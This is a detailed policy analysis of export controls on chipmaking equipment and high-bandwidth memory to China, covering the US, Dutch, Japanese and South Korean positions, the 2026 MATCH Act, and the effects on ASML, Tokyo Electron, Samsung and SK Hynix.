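In July 2019, as ASML was preparing to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, the United States persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the export licence, according to Reuters reporting cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The Dutch government has not allowed an EUV machine to be exported to China since. The Dutch defence ministry supported the cancellation, which needed no new law because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list.

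American controls on American machines were looser at the time. When the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it said it would generally refuse licences only for goods "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nanometres or finer. Hardly any machine met that test, because a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its equipment for the next generation of chips. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. Officials approved 110 and denied 22, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

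In October 2022 the United States stopped selling China 11 types of machine needed only for advanced chips. It also barred the sale of any American chipmaking equipment to Chinese plants that make advanced chips. Washington had consulted its allies but acted alone, partly because Chinese firms were buying machines as fast as they could and partly to show that it would bear costs itself. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* called acting alone a gamble. It estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

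The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal in late January 2023, though some officials preferred to call it an "understanding". They published no text, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely. People familiar with the deal told CSIS that it covered advanced lithography machines and included a promise not to fill orders that American companies no longer could.

To carry out the agreement, the Netherlands and Japan had to impose controls beyond the Wassenaar list. That list covers lithography machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller, but its formula for calculating feature size sets *k* at 0.35 and ignores multiple patterning. Under that formula, the smallest feature an immersion machine can print is no finer than 50 nanometres, so the list does not cover it.

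Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July 2023, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. The requirement applied to sales outside a group of 42 "friendly" markets, according to Li, of the trade publication JW Insights. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered ASML's three most advanced immersion models. Neither country named China. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government gave three aims: to prevent undesirable uses of Dutch goods, such as in weapons, to avoid long-term dependence on others, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

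China complained to the World Trade Organization that the American rules were disguised trade restrictions meant to preserve an American lead. In April 2023, Chinese officials then called on the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to notify the organization of their arrangement, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*.

Both partners later added to their lists. In 2024 Japan added electron microscopes for examining chips and technology for the newest type of transistor. That September, the Netherlands took over licensing from the United States for two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In April 2025 it added more measurement and inspection equipment.

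In December 2024, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines made abroad but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which already had similar controls on exports of advanced machines to all of China. The rule covers machines made in South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, even by subsidiaries of Dutch and Japanese companies, which makes it harder for those companies to avoid their home country's controls by producing abroad. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) called for suspending the exemption until allies fully match the American rules, and a bill now before Congress would force closer matching.

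### What the delay cost

The last Dutch deliveries under old licences were due by 1 January 2024, almost 15 months after the American rules appeared. Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy more equipment. Their imports of chipmaking machines rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data cited by CSIS.

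The rush is clearest for Dutch machines. By the end of July 2023, China had imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography equipment, more than the $2.36 billion ASML had expected for the whole year, according to Shen's *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged*. The Japanese figures are mixed. Imports from Japan rose 41.6% between May and June, according to SCMP's *Tech war*, but June's total was 10.5% lower than a year earlier.

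China would have bought some of these machines anyway, because it was building many plants for older kinds of chips. But equipment makers told CSIS that they called their Chinese customers "non-market demand" because these customers bought for strategic reasons rather than profit. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International said Chinese buyers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Many machines were probably still uninstalled, so stockpiling may have delayed the effect of the controls by several years.

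### Where the three sets of rules differ

The partners' weaker controls on services have had practical effects. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC kept receiving significant technical advice from foreigners after October 2022, but only from non-Americans.

The United States by default refuses licences to sell advanced machines to Chinese-owned plants. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has published such a policy, and CSIS pointed out in 2023 that the Dutch might adopt one without announcing it. Outsiders therefore have to judge Dutch and Japanese policy by what gets shipped.

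Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has a broad public list of Chinese chipmakers comparable to the American Entity List, although both restrict some machines for certain users. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales figures from all five large toolmakers and counted sales to Chinese companies that were on any of three American restricted lists at the time. The three American firms' sales to those companies fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. The committee did not allege that any of these sales broke the law.

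These figures overstate the amount of backfill. ASML's lithography machines had no American equivalents to replace, so Tokyo Electron's sales are more relevant. American companies also kept selling to firms that Washington had not yet listed. In 2024, two of them earned 20% of their worldwide revenue from Chinese companies that were on a restricted list by February 2025, compared with 19% for ASML and Tokyo Electron. Chinese groups can set up new companies faster than American officials can list them, and allied user lists would have the same weakness.

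Controls on particular models had a clearer effect. Chinese orders for two of ASML's restricted models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero. But most Chinese plants could still buy the older NXT:1980i, which can also make 7-nanometre chips, and orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The committee wants to ban sales of these older machines to all of China because nobody can easily check which plant ends up using them.

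### China's chip output

Huawei released a phone in August 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Chinese state media called the phone proof that American sanctions had failed. The processor shows that SMIC kept advancing after October 2022, but it is little evidence of how well the joint controls work, because they had barely begun. SMIC had been developing the process since at least early 2020 and already owned nearly all the equipment for it.

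Production figures for AI chips are better evidence. In 2023 CSIS calculated that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year, even with low yields, if it devoted 35,000 wafers a month to them. The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 in China in 2025. Press reports put the figure at about 250,000, and one outside analysis put it at 800,000, partly because of stockpiled components. American companies were expected to install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year, many of them at least twice as powerful as Huawei's best.

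The low output suggests that the controls hurt production, but the machine controls were not the only cause. The United States had also restricted the memory that AI chips need and Huawei's use of foreign chip factories, and SMIC also had to make phone chips.

The lithography limit may also be loosening. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says China's several hundred DUV machines will "almost certainly" be able to print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. A die is the bare piece of silicon inside a finished chip, and Huawei's best AI chip uses two. The analysis that put 2025 output at 800,000 chips forecast a drop to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce. If both forecasts are right, the memory shortage now limits China's AI chip production more than a lack of lithography machines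 does.

### China's own machines

Chinese toolmakers' share of world equipment sales rose from 1.3% in 2020 to 3.2% in 2023. In China, they had 10% to 15% of the market, almost all of it in machines for older chips.

Lithography was China's weakest area in chipmaking tools. *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* (Fang, 2025) describes a July 2025 study by CSET, the Georgetown research group, which found that China had made little progress in lithography over five years. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin) reports that a year later a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began producing immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML sold 129 immersion machines in 2024, about 90 of them to China. Aishengna could not soon replace those imports even if its machines worked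 as well as ASML's, and Potkin's source said they were still far from that.

China also has a prototype EUV machine. A team that included former ASML engineers completed it in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's designs, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. The engineers worked under false names, and the team used parts from ASML machines. Huawei had been recruiting ASML staff, especially Chinese employees, since at least 2020, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology. The confidentiality clauses in ASML's contracts are hard to enforce in China.

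The prototype shows a limit of controls on machines. A complete EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, so parts are easier to move, and knowledge is easier still. Even a Dutch version of the American rule on citizens' services would generally not bind a Chinese engineer who had left ASML and returned to China.

According to Engadget's *China reportedly has a prototype EUV machine built by ex-ASML employees*, the Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, while others think 2030 is more likely. In June 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines might be running in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

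CSIS has published both sides of the argument over whether the controls caused this competition. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that they "clearly accelerated" China's efforts to replace foreign technology. But CSIS's earlier study reports that the 2015 roadmap for "Made in China 2025" already called for home-made immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030, and that China advanced fastest in fields such as solar cells, where the United States imposed no export controls. Chinese toolmakers' research spending also grew more slowly after 2021 than before, though still quickly.

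The dates support the second view for immersion machines, which arrived about a year later than planned. They do not settle the question, because China might have fallen further behind its plan if its chipmakers could have bought freely from ASML.

### What the Netherlands wants

China accounted for 36% of ASML's total sales in 2024 but only about 16% in the first half of 2026. ASML can probably withstand the loss. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, once said that if China were shut out, chipmakers would build their plants elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". He worried more about a future competitor, and warned in March 2023 that new controls would push China to create its own chip industry, according to Fortune (2023).

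The Dutch government shares the American concern about weapons, and its aim of technological leadership gives it a separate reason to withhold EUV machines. It has less reason to block sales of older machines to plants that make chips for cars and washing machines. It also wants to make these decisions itself. In 2024 it took over from the United States the licensing of the two older immersion models, and so tightened its own rules. In November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said of the American bill that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

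### What Japan wants

Tokyo Electron is easier to replace than ASML, so it risks losing customers for good. Figures from the House Select Committee on the CCP imply that it sold about $5.8 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, just over half of it to companies that were on an American restricted list by early 2025. If Japan had copied those lists, the company could have lost about $3 billion a year in sales. The Japanese government has a strong interest in American competitors giving up the same sales. It also tied its controls to help for its own industry. When it announced them in 2023, the trade minister promised more money for Rapidus, a new Japanese maker of advanced chips.

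Japan's security interests are closer to Washington's than the Netherlands' are. Japan has a territorial dispute with China over islands in the East China Sea, and its westernmost island is just over 100 kilometres from Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a situation in which Japanese law could allow the country to use force. China responded by advising its citizens not to travel to Japan and halting seafood imports, and in January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users.

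This dispute gives Japan more reason to keep advanced machines from China's military, but also more reason to fear retaliation. In 2010, during an earlier clash over the islands, China held back shipments of rare earths, metals that Japanese factories need for magnets and electronics. China still refined 85% of the world's rare earths in 2021. Park recounts that when Japan joined the chip controls in 2023, some of its policymakers and business leaders worried about provoking Beijing and hurting firms that depend on Chinese customers.

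## The MATCH Act: an American deadline for allies

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Trump administration has not substantively updated the controls on chipmaking machines since December 2024. Congress is now trying to tighten them by law. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make these machines 150 days to match stricter American controls. If a country missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's exports.

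Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. A bipartisan group of senators introduced their version on 13 April. Congressional leaders have since put a softened version into the annual defence bill and released the negotiated text on 8 December. As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on it.

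### Which machines and which plants

The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced in April, bans four kinds of equipment for all of China:

- immersion lithography machines
- cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes in very cold wafers, mainly for flash memory
- tools that deposit cobalt, which chipmakers use in very fine wiring
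- tools that make through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked memory chips

The ban would apply "regardless of overlay". Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the last. Existing rules use it to separate ASML's best immersion machines from the older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese plants can still buy. The bill would end those sales, even to plants that make chips for cars. Officials would also have to add to the ban any other machine that no Chinese company makes both in high volume and to the market leader's standard.

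The bill would also ban shipments of almost anything with American content, even a replacement circuit board, to Chinese plants that make advanced chips. The same ban would cover every facility of SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese toolmakers, as well as their joint ventures and research partners.

The House bill names 15 Chinese firms in its opening findings and the Senate bill only five, but the difference matters little because the ten extra firms are toolmakers, and both bills cut off every toolmaker headquartered in China. The one possible exception is ACM Research, whose parent company is in California. Both bills spare foreign companies' existing plants in China, such as Samsung's.

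The ban on servicing may matter more than the ban on sales, because China already has several hundred DUV machines. The bill defines servicing to include repairs, remote software updates, training and maintenance advice. Today a Dutch engineer can often give SMIC help that an American cannot, but under the bill ASML could not even calibrate an immersion machine in a Chinese-owned plant.

### What has to happen in 150 days

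Officials would have 60 days from enactment to list the machines and plants. After 90 days they would brief Congress on their talks with allies and on incentives that might help. By day 150 they would have to report whether each supplier country had banned the listed machines for all of China and adopted a policy of refusing licences for the listed plants.

An ally could instead use "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". That wording would help the Dutch government, which avoids naming China and has no public list of Chinese chipmakers. The government could comply by refusing licence applications without announcing a policy. Stopping engineers from servicing machines might be harder, because Dutch controls on services mainly cover work on weapons.

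Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the secretaries of defence and energy agreed. They would have to certify that the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and that the delay served American security even though China might use it to stockpile machines.

Even 240 days would be fast. After the American rules of October 2022, Japan took about nine months to bring its own controls into force, and the Netherlands took about eleven. Those controls covered certain machines but did not include the bans on named companies and on servicing that the bill requires.

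If an ally still had no matching controls, the United States could expand the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over any machine with "more than zero percent" controlled American content, or with a chip presumed to have been made using American technology. It could also forbid the use of essential American components in machines bound for China. ASML is vulnerable to such a ban because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego. If the ally later adopted matching controls, officials could lift the American ones, but they would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had seriously weakened its rules.

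The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has the same basic design but is gentler towards allies.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers American controls on an ally's exports | Officials list the ally as lacking matching controls | Officials also certify that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would harm US security |
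| When China's own production keeps a machine off the list | Chinese firms make it "in high volume" and as well as the market leader | Chinese firms can meet 75% of demand with a machine that foreign makers of advanced chips would willingly choose |
| Plants tied to a banned firm | Includes plants it once owned and plants that manufacture at its direction | Covers present ownership, operation and partnerships |
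| Expiry | After five years | None |

The Senate's trigger does not cover an ally that has not matched the controls while talks are still making progress. Officials could not truthfully certify either that the ally had complied or that diplomacy had failed, so an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel could keep talking. The Senate bill describes an agreement, with "positive incentives" for allies, as the best and most sustainable path, but neither bill sets aside money for incentives.

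### From April to December

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8, according to *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*. Allies and American technology companies somewhat weakened the bill. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* describes a later draft that dropped several restrictions but kept the ban on immersion machines for all of China.

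Reports in early December conflicted on whether the MATCH Act would pass this year. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The defence bill released later that day included the MATCH Act.

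In Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), Chris McGuire, the former White House official who had urged Congress to end the allies' exemption, said the compromise was softer than the original. He said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports to China of several critical advanced tools that are now allowed. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, adds that the text would press allies to stop maintaining tools in Chinese chip plants.

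The House could vote within days, but the Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a much better chance of becoming law as part of it than on its own.

### The supporters' case

Supporters argue that American companies have given up sales in China that allied companies can still make. The best evidence here comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which found that ASML and Tokyo Electron sold more to restricted Chinese companies while American toolmakers sold less. The *PRIMER* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, an American foreign policy group, describes the gap poorly. It says that existing controls do not stop allies from buying American technology and reselling it to China, but ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly sell machines they make themselves.

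The bill would make competition more equal, but American toolmakers would also lose sales, because it tightens the rules on their own machines. *Bolting the door* estimates that about $19 billion of the three largest American toolmakers' 2025 revenue from China is at risk. In return, they would get a promise that their rivals will give up business too.

Supporters expect the most from the ban on servicing. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, argues that lithography machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them. Without that attention, the group says, Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete "within a few years". Chinese engineers could keep some machines running by taking parts from others, and Huawei has already recruited people from ASML. But improvised repairs would probably reduce the machines' output and their accuracy, which multiple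 patterning depends on.

The bill would also take discretion away from the Commerce Department, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* points out. Supporters think this makes the threat more credible. In 2025 the administration suspended the Affiliates Rule, which had applied to Nexperia, after a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The administration would find it harder to suspend a duty that Congress had written into law.

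### The Dutch and European case against it

The Dutch government's main objection is to the United States deciding what ASML can sell. It told *Politico* that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China, as Quell reported.

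Dutch ministers were already visiting Washington about the bill in June, and Sjoerdsma planned another trip for 9 and 10 December. They also sought help in Brussels. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch view that export controls are a national decision. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said allies should agree on restrictions through consultation. The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026) suggests that the campaign may have come too late.

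The Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, also says that ASML's exports will not give China a technological advantage. This is the weakest part of the Dutch case, because ASML's NXT:1980i can make 7-nanometre chips. The Dutch objection to the bill's breadth is stronger. Chinese plants also use immersion machines to make ordinary chips, and the bill would stop sales and repairs whether the machines make advanced chips or ordinary ones.

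ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made a different argument in October, saying that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. This argument is stronger against the bill than it was against the 2023 controls, which still let Chinese chipmakers buy ASML's older models. Under the bill, every Chinese buyer of an immersion machine would have to turn to a domestic supplier such as Shanghai Aishengna. But Aishengna's planned output for 2027 is less than a quarter of what ASML sold to China in 2024, so even with guaranteed customers it would need years to fill the gap.

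Beijing denounced the plan to attach the measures to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

### What ASML and Tokyo Electron could lose

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, gives the highest estimate for ASML, $9 billion in sales. That is about equal to ASML's machine sales to China in 2025. AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV* puts China's share of ASML's sales that year at 33%, and 33% of its $27.5 billion in machine sales is $9.1 billion.

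The figure is probably too high as a forecast. ASML also sells China simpler DUV machines that work without water, and the countrywide ban does not name these. Demand for AI chips is strong enough that customers elsewhere might buy some of the machines that China could not.

Two of ASML's German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, also have sales at stake. Zeiss is more exposed because it makes the lenses for the machines China buys. Trumpf's lasers go into EUV machines, which China already cannot buy.

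In Japan, the bill would affect Tokyo Electron and Nikon most. Tokyo Electron sells roughly $3 billion a year to restricted Chinese companies, a reasonable guide to what it could lose, although the bill's list of firms is not identical. It could also lose sales to other Chinese plants, because factories link each lithography machine to a coating and developing machine, which it makes. Nikon is the only company besides ASML that sells immersion machines outside China, so Chinese buyers could turn to Nikon if the Netherlands banned sales and Japan did not.

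The loudest opposition has come from the Dutch government, and Japan's interests are more mixed. The bill would hold Tokyo Electron and its American rivals to the same limits. Japan also has more to fear than the Netherlands from both China's military and Chinese retaliation. It might even prefer to miss the deadline. Japan would then lose control over its own exports, but it could tell China that the ban was an American decision.

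### Would the threat work?

A threat can speed up agreement when the ally can regain control by acting itself. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of two older models of ASML immersion lithography machines to advanced Chinese plants, because the machines contained American parts. Within a year the Dutch government had introduced its own licence requirement and taken over the decisions, but this changed who decided more than it changed what China could buy.

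The MATCH Act's demands are much greater, and its opponents have had reason to wait, because lobbying could and did weaken the bill while it was pending. An ally that had adopted the April demands at once would have accepted restrictions that Congress later dropped. The deadline can put real pressure on governments only once it is law. Even then they may resist, as European governments did in 1982 when Washington tried to stop their companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline.

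Companies could respond by removing American parts. Under the April text this would not help them legally, because nearly every machine contains a chip that the bill presumes was made with American technology. But it would weaken American leverage in practice, because Washington could no longer stop a machine by withholding a part it needs, such as a laser from San Diego. It would have to punish a foreign company for a sale that is legal in that company's own country.

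For ASML, such a redesign would be slow and risky. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, makes similar lasers for DUV machines, but ASML would have to replace many other parts too, and it needs its American customers. Makers of simpler tools could switch sooner. The compromise may give them a stronger incentive to switch if it bans American technology in particular exports, as McGuire's description suggests. The threat is therefore likely to work best in its first few years and to weaken as companies find other suppliers.

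With a deadline, Chinese buyers also know how long they can keep buying. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026, up from 16% in the first half. If total sales are similar in both halves, China's share in the second half would be about 24%. Some of that could be stockpiling ahead of the law, although ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says Chinese demand comes from companies continuing to build chip plants.

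## Memory for AI chips: South Korea

The MATCH Act would take years to have its full effect, because China already owns several hundred DUV machines. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a more immediate problem for Chinese makers of AI chips. South Korean companies earn about 83% of global HBM revenue, but they run large factories in China that depend on American permission.

### Why an AI processor needs it

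A processor can only work as fast as data reach it. For every word or part of a word that a language model writes, the processor has to reread the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A standard memory module sends data over 64 connections, while an HBM stack uses at least 1,024. Each connection in HBM3E, a recent generation, runs at 9.2 gigabits per second or more, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). At that speed, one stack delivers 1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8, or about 1,180 gigabytes per second, compared with about 51 for a typical module.

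Suppose a model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes. Eight HBM3E stacks could deliver all of them about 135 times a second, compared with about 6 times for eight ordinary memory modules. A data centre can raise its total output by serving many users with each reading, but each user would still wait far longer for an answer with ordinary memory.

HBM is made of stacked chips of DRAM, the working memory found in every computer. The manufacturer etches thousands of tiny holes into each memory chip, fills them with copper and grinds the chip thin. It then stacks 8, 12 or 16 of these chips on a base chip and joins them with microscopic bumps of solder. SK Hynix melts all the bumps in a stack at once and fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron place a film between the layers and press them together with heat. A newer method, hybrid bonding, joins copper to copper without solder. A packaging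 company mounts the finished stacks beside the processor.

One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 95% chance of working, 66% of eight-layer stacks would work (0.95⁸), but only 54% of twelve-layer stacks would. Manufacturers therefore guard what they know about heat, warping and alignment as closely as their chip designs.

### Who makes it

Three companies make nearly all of the world's HBM. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gives their shares for the second quarter of 2026, and EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) describes how they changed from the first quarter. The figures for all DRAM are estimates by the research firm Counterpoint, reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

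| Share of revenue in 2026 | HBM, first quarter | HBM, second quarter | All DRAM, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 58% | 50% | 29% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 21% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron (United States) | 21% | 18% | 21% |
| CXMT (China) | Negligible | Negligible | 9% |

Samsung is catching up with SK Hynix, and Counterpoint expects it to lead the HBM market in 2027. That would not change South Korea's importance, because both companies are South Korean and their combined share rose from 79% to 83%. Micron could not replace them soon, since most large new memory plants will not start production until 2028.

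If Micron alone stopped selling memory to China, Chinese buyers could still turn to companies with more than four-fifths of the market. If Samsung and SK Hynix stopped too, hardly any supplier outside China could replace them, so this control needs the cooperation of fewer countries than most. But American AI companies depend on the same Korean factories, so Washington could not punish Samsung or SK Hynix severely without hurting its own industry. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that the United States also needs Korean cooperation for its wider chip plans.

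### The rule of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced that HBM would need a licence to go to China, and it gave companies until the end of the month to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) defines the controlled memory by this measure:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth ÷ area of the stack

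The threshold is a bandwidth density of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which every HBM stack then in production exceeded. An HBM3E stack, which measures about 11 by 11 millimetres, has a density of nearly 10. The bureau chose density because chip designers could have got around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more stacks of a smaller size.

The foreign direct product rule extends the control to Korean factories. Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) explains that memory made outside the United States is subject to American law if it meets the rule's tests for products and users. Korean memory plants use American etching, deposition and inspection machines, so their output counts as a product of American technology. SK Hynix therefore needs a licence from Washington to ship a memory stack from Korea to a Chinese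 chip designer, even if no American is involved in the sale.

Officials will normally refuse such a licence if the buyer is Chinese and approve it if the buyer is a foreign company's plant in China. An exception covers older memory with a density below 3.3. American and allied manufacturers can send it to a packaging plant without a licence if the chip's designer buys it directly and the finished chip is too weak to fall under the AI chip controls. If a Chinese-owned plant does the packaging, the manufacturer must get the finished chips back, count the memory stacks in them, and investigate if more than 1% are missing.

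The memory rule doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor. The rules for processors apply instead, so a weak processor with powerful memory attached could still be legal to sell. In 2025 analysts reported that Chinese buyers had obtained Samsung memory in this form and planned to detach it. Chinese companies had also stockpiled HBM before the rule. According to press reports in August 2024, China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year.

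By October 2026 Chinese chipmakers were seeking HBM through unofficial channels, where it could cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters. Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%. These prices suggest that the control makes HBM scarce in China, although some still gets through. But memory has become much more expensive everywhere, so the control is not the only reason for the high prices. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly five times that of a year earlier, mainly because of higher prices.

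### Why Korea has no exemption

Japan and the Netherlands are exempt from the part of the December 2024 rules that covers foreign chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the exempt governments belong to the international export control groups and have the power to control the important machines. South Korea belongs to those groups too but had not yet applied its new legal power to advanced chip technology.

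Even a place on that list would not have exempted Korean memory from the American licence requirement, because the exemption covers only machines. HBM shipped to China from Japan would also need a licence. This limit matters more to South Korea because it makes most of the world's HBM.

CSIS says that South Korea might win an exemption for machines and memory if it adopted equivalent controls. Neither Seoul nor Washington has announced an exemption, so Korean companies apparently still need American licences as of December 2026.

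The South Korean government may not be in a hurry to adopt its own controls. They would give it back the right to decide over exports, but China would then hold it responsible for refusals. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, China stopped group tours to the country and closed most of the supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, which had provided the land. For now, South Korea can tell China that the memory ban is American policy. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) calls the result "de facto compliance".

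### Korean factories in China

Samsung makes flash memory, which stores files, in the Chinese city of Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. The plants produce large volumes of the companies' less advanced products and need regular upgrades to keep costs down.

The October 2022 controls could have cut these plants off from American machines. The United States first gave both companies a one-year waiver. In October 2023 it replaced the waiver with "validated end-user" status, which let them bring in approved equipment indefinitely without a separate licence for each shipment. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end that status at the end of the year, calling it a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running but did not intend to let them expand or upgrade.

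The companies have needed approval every year since then. On 9 December 2026 they were still waiting for permission for 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*. 홍 (2026), in *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외*, reports that the American defence bill would exempt foreign companies' existing plants in China from its new controls. The companies would still need the yearly licences, which are a separate requirement.

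Annual approval gives Washington regular leverage over two companies it needs, but using that leverage can put investment in the United States at risk. Solidigm, an American subsidiary of SK Hynix, planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory plants in Marcy, New York, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). It hoped to help pay for them by expanding production in Dalian. In November, Wang reported in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (2026) that Washington had held back approval for the American equipment this expansion required. According to 권, Reuters reported a month later that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, although the company says only that it has made no final decision.

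American officials had reason to hesitate, since a larger plant in Dalian would also train more engineers whom Chinese memory makers could hire. But flash memory is much less important to AI processors than HBM, so the United States may have lost a major investment to prevent a fairly small transfer of technology.

The uncertainty also helps Chinese toolmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix are spending more on their Chinese flash plants through 2027 while access to Western machines becomes less predictable, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). They have also been testing Chinese machines, which cost 20% to 30% less, in case the United States tightens its rules on sales and repairs, according to the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026). If they buy these machines, Chinese toolmakers would get feedback on what to improve from two of the world's most experienced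 customers.

### China as a customer and a rival

About a third of South Korea's chip exports went to mainland China in 2024, and further exports went through Hong Kong. A ban on one product could therefore endanger much larger sales of ordinary memory. The direct cost of the HBM ban is low for now because memory is in short supply and the companies can sell almost everything they make to buyers elsewhere. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports that American cloud companies were ordering extra memory on top of their long-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026. The cost of the ban will rise when the shortage ends.

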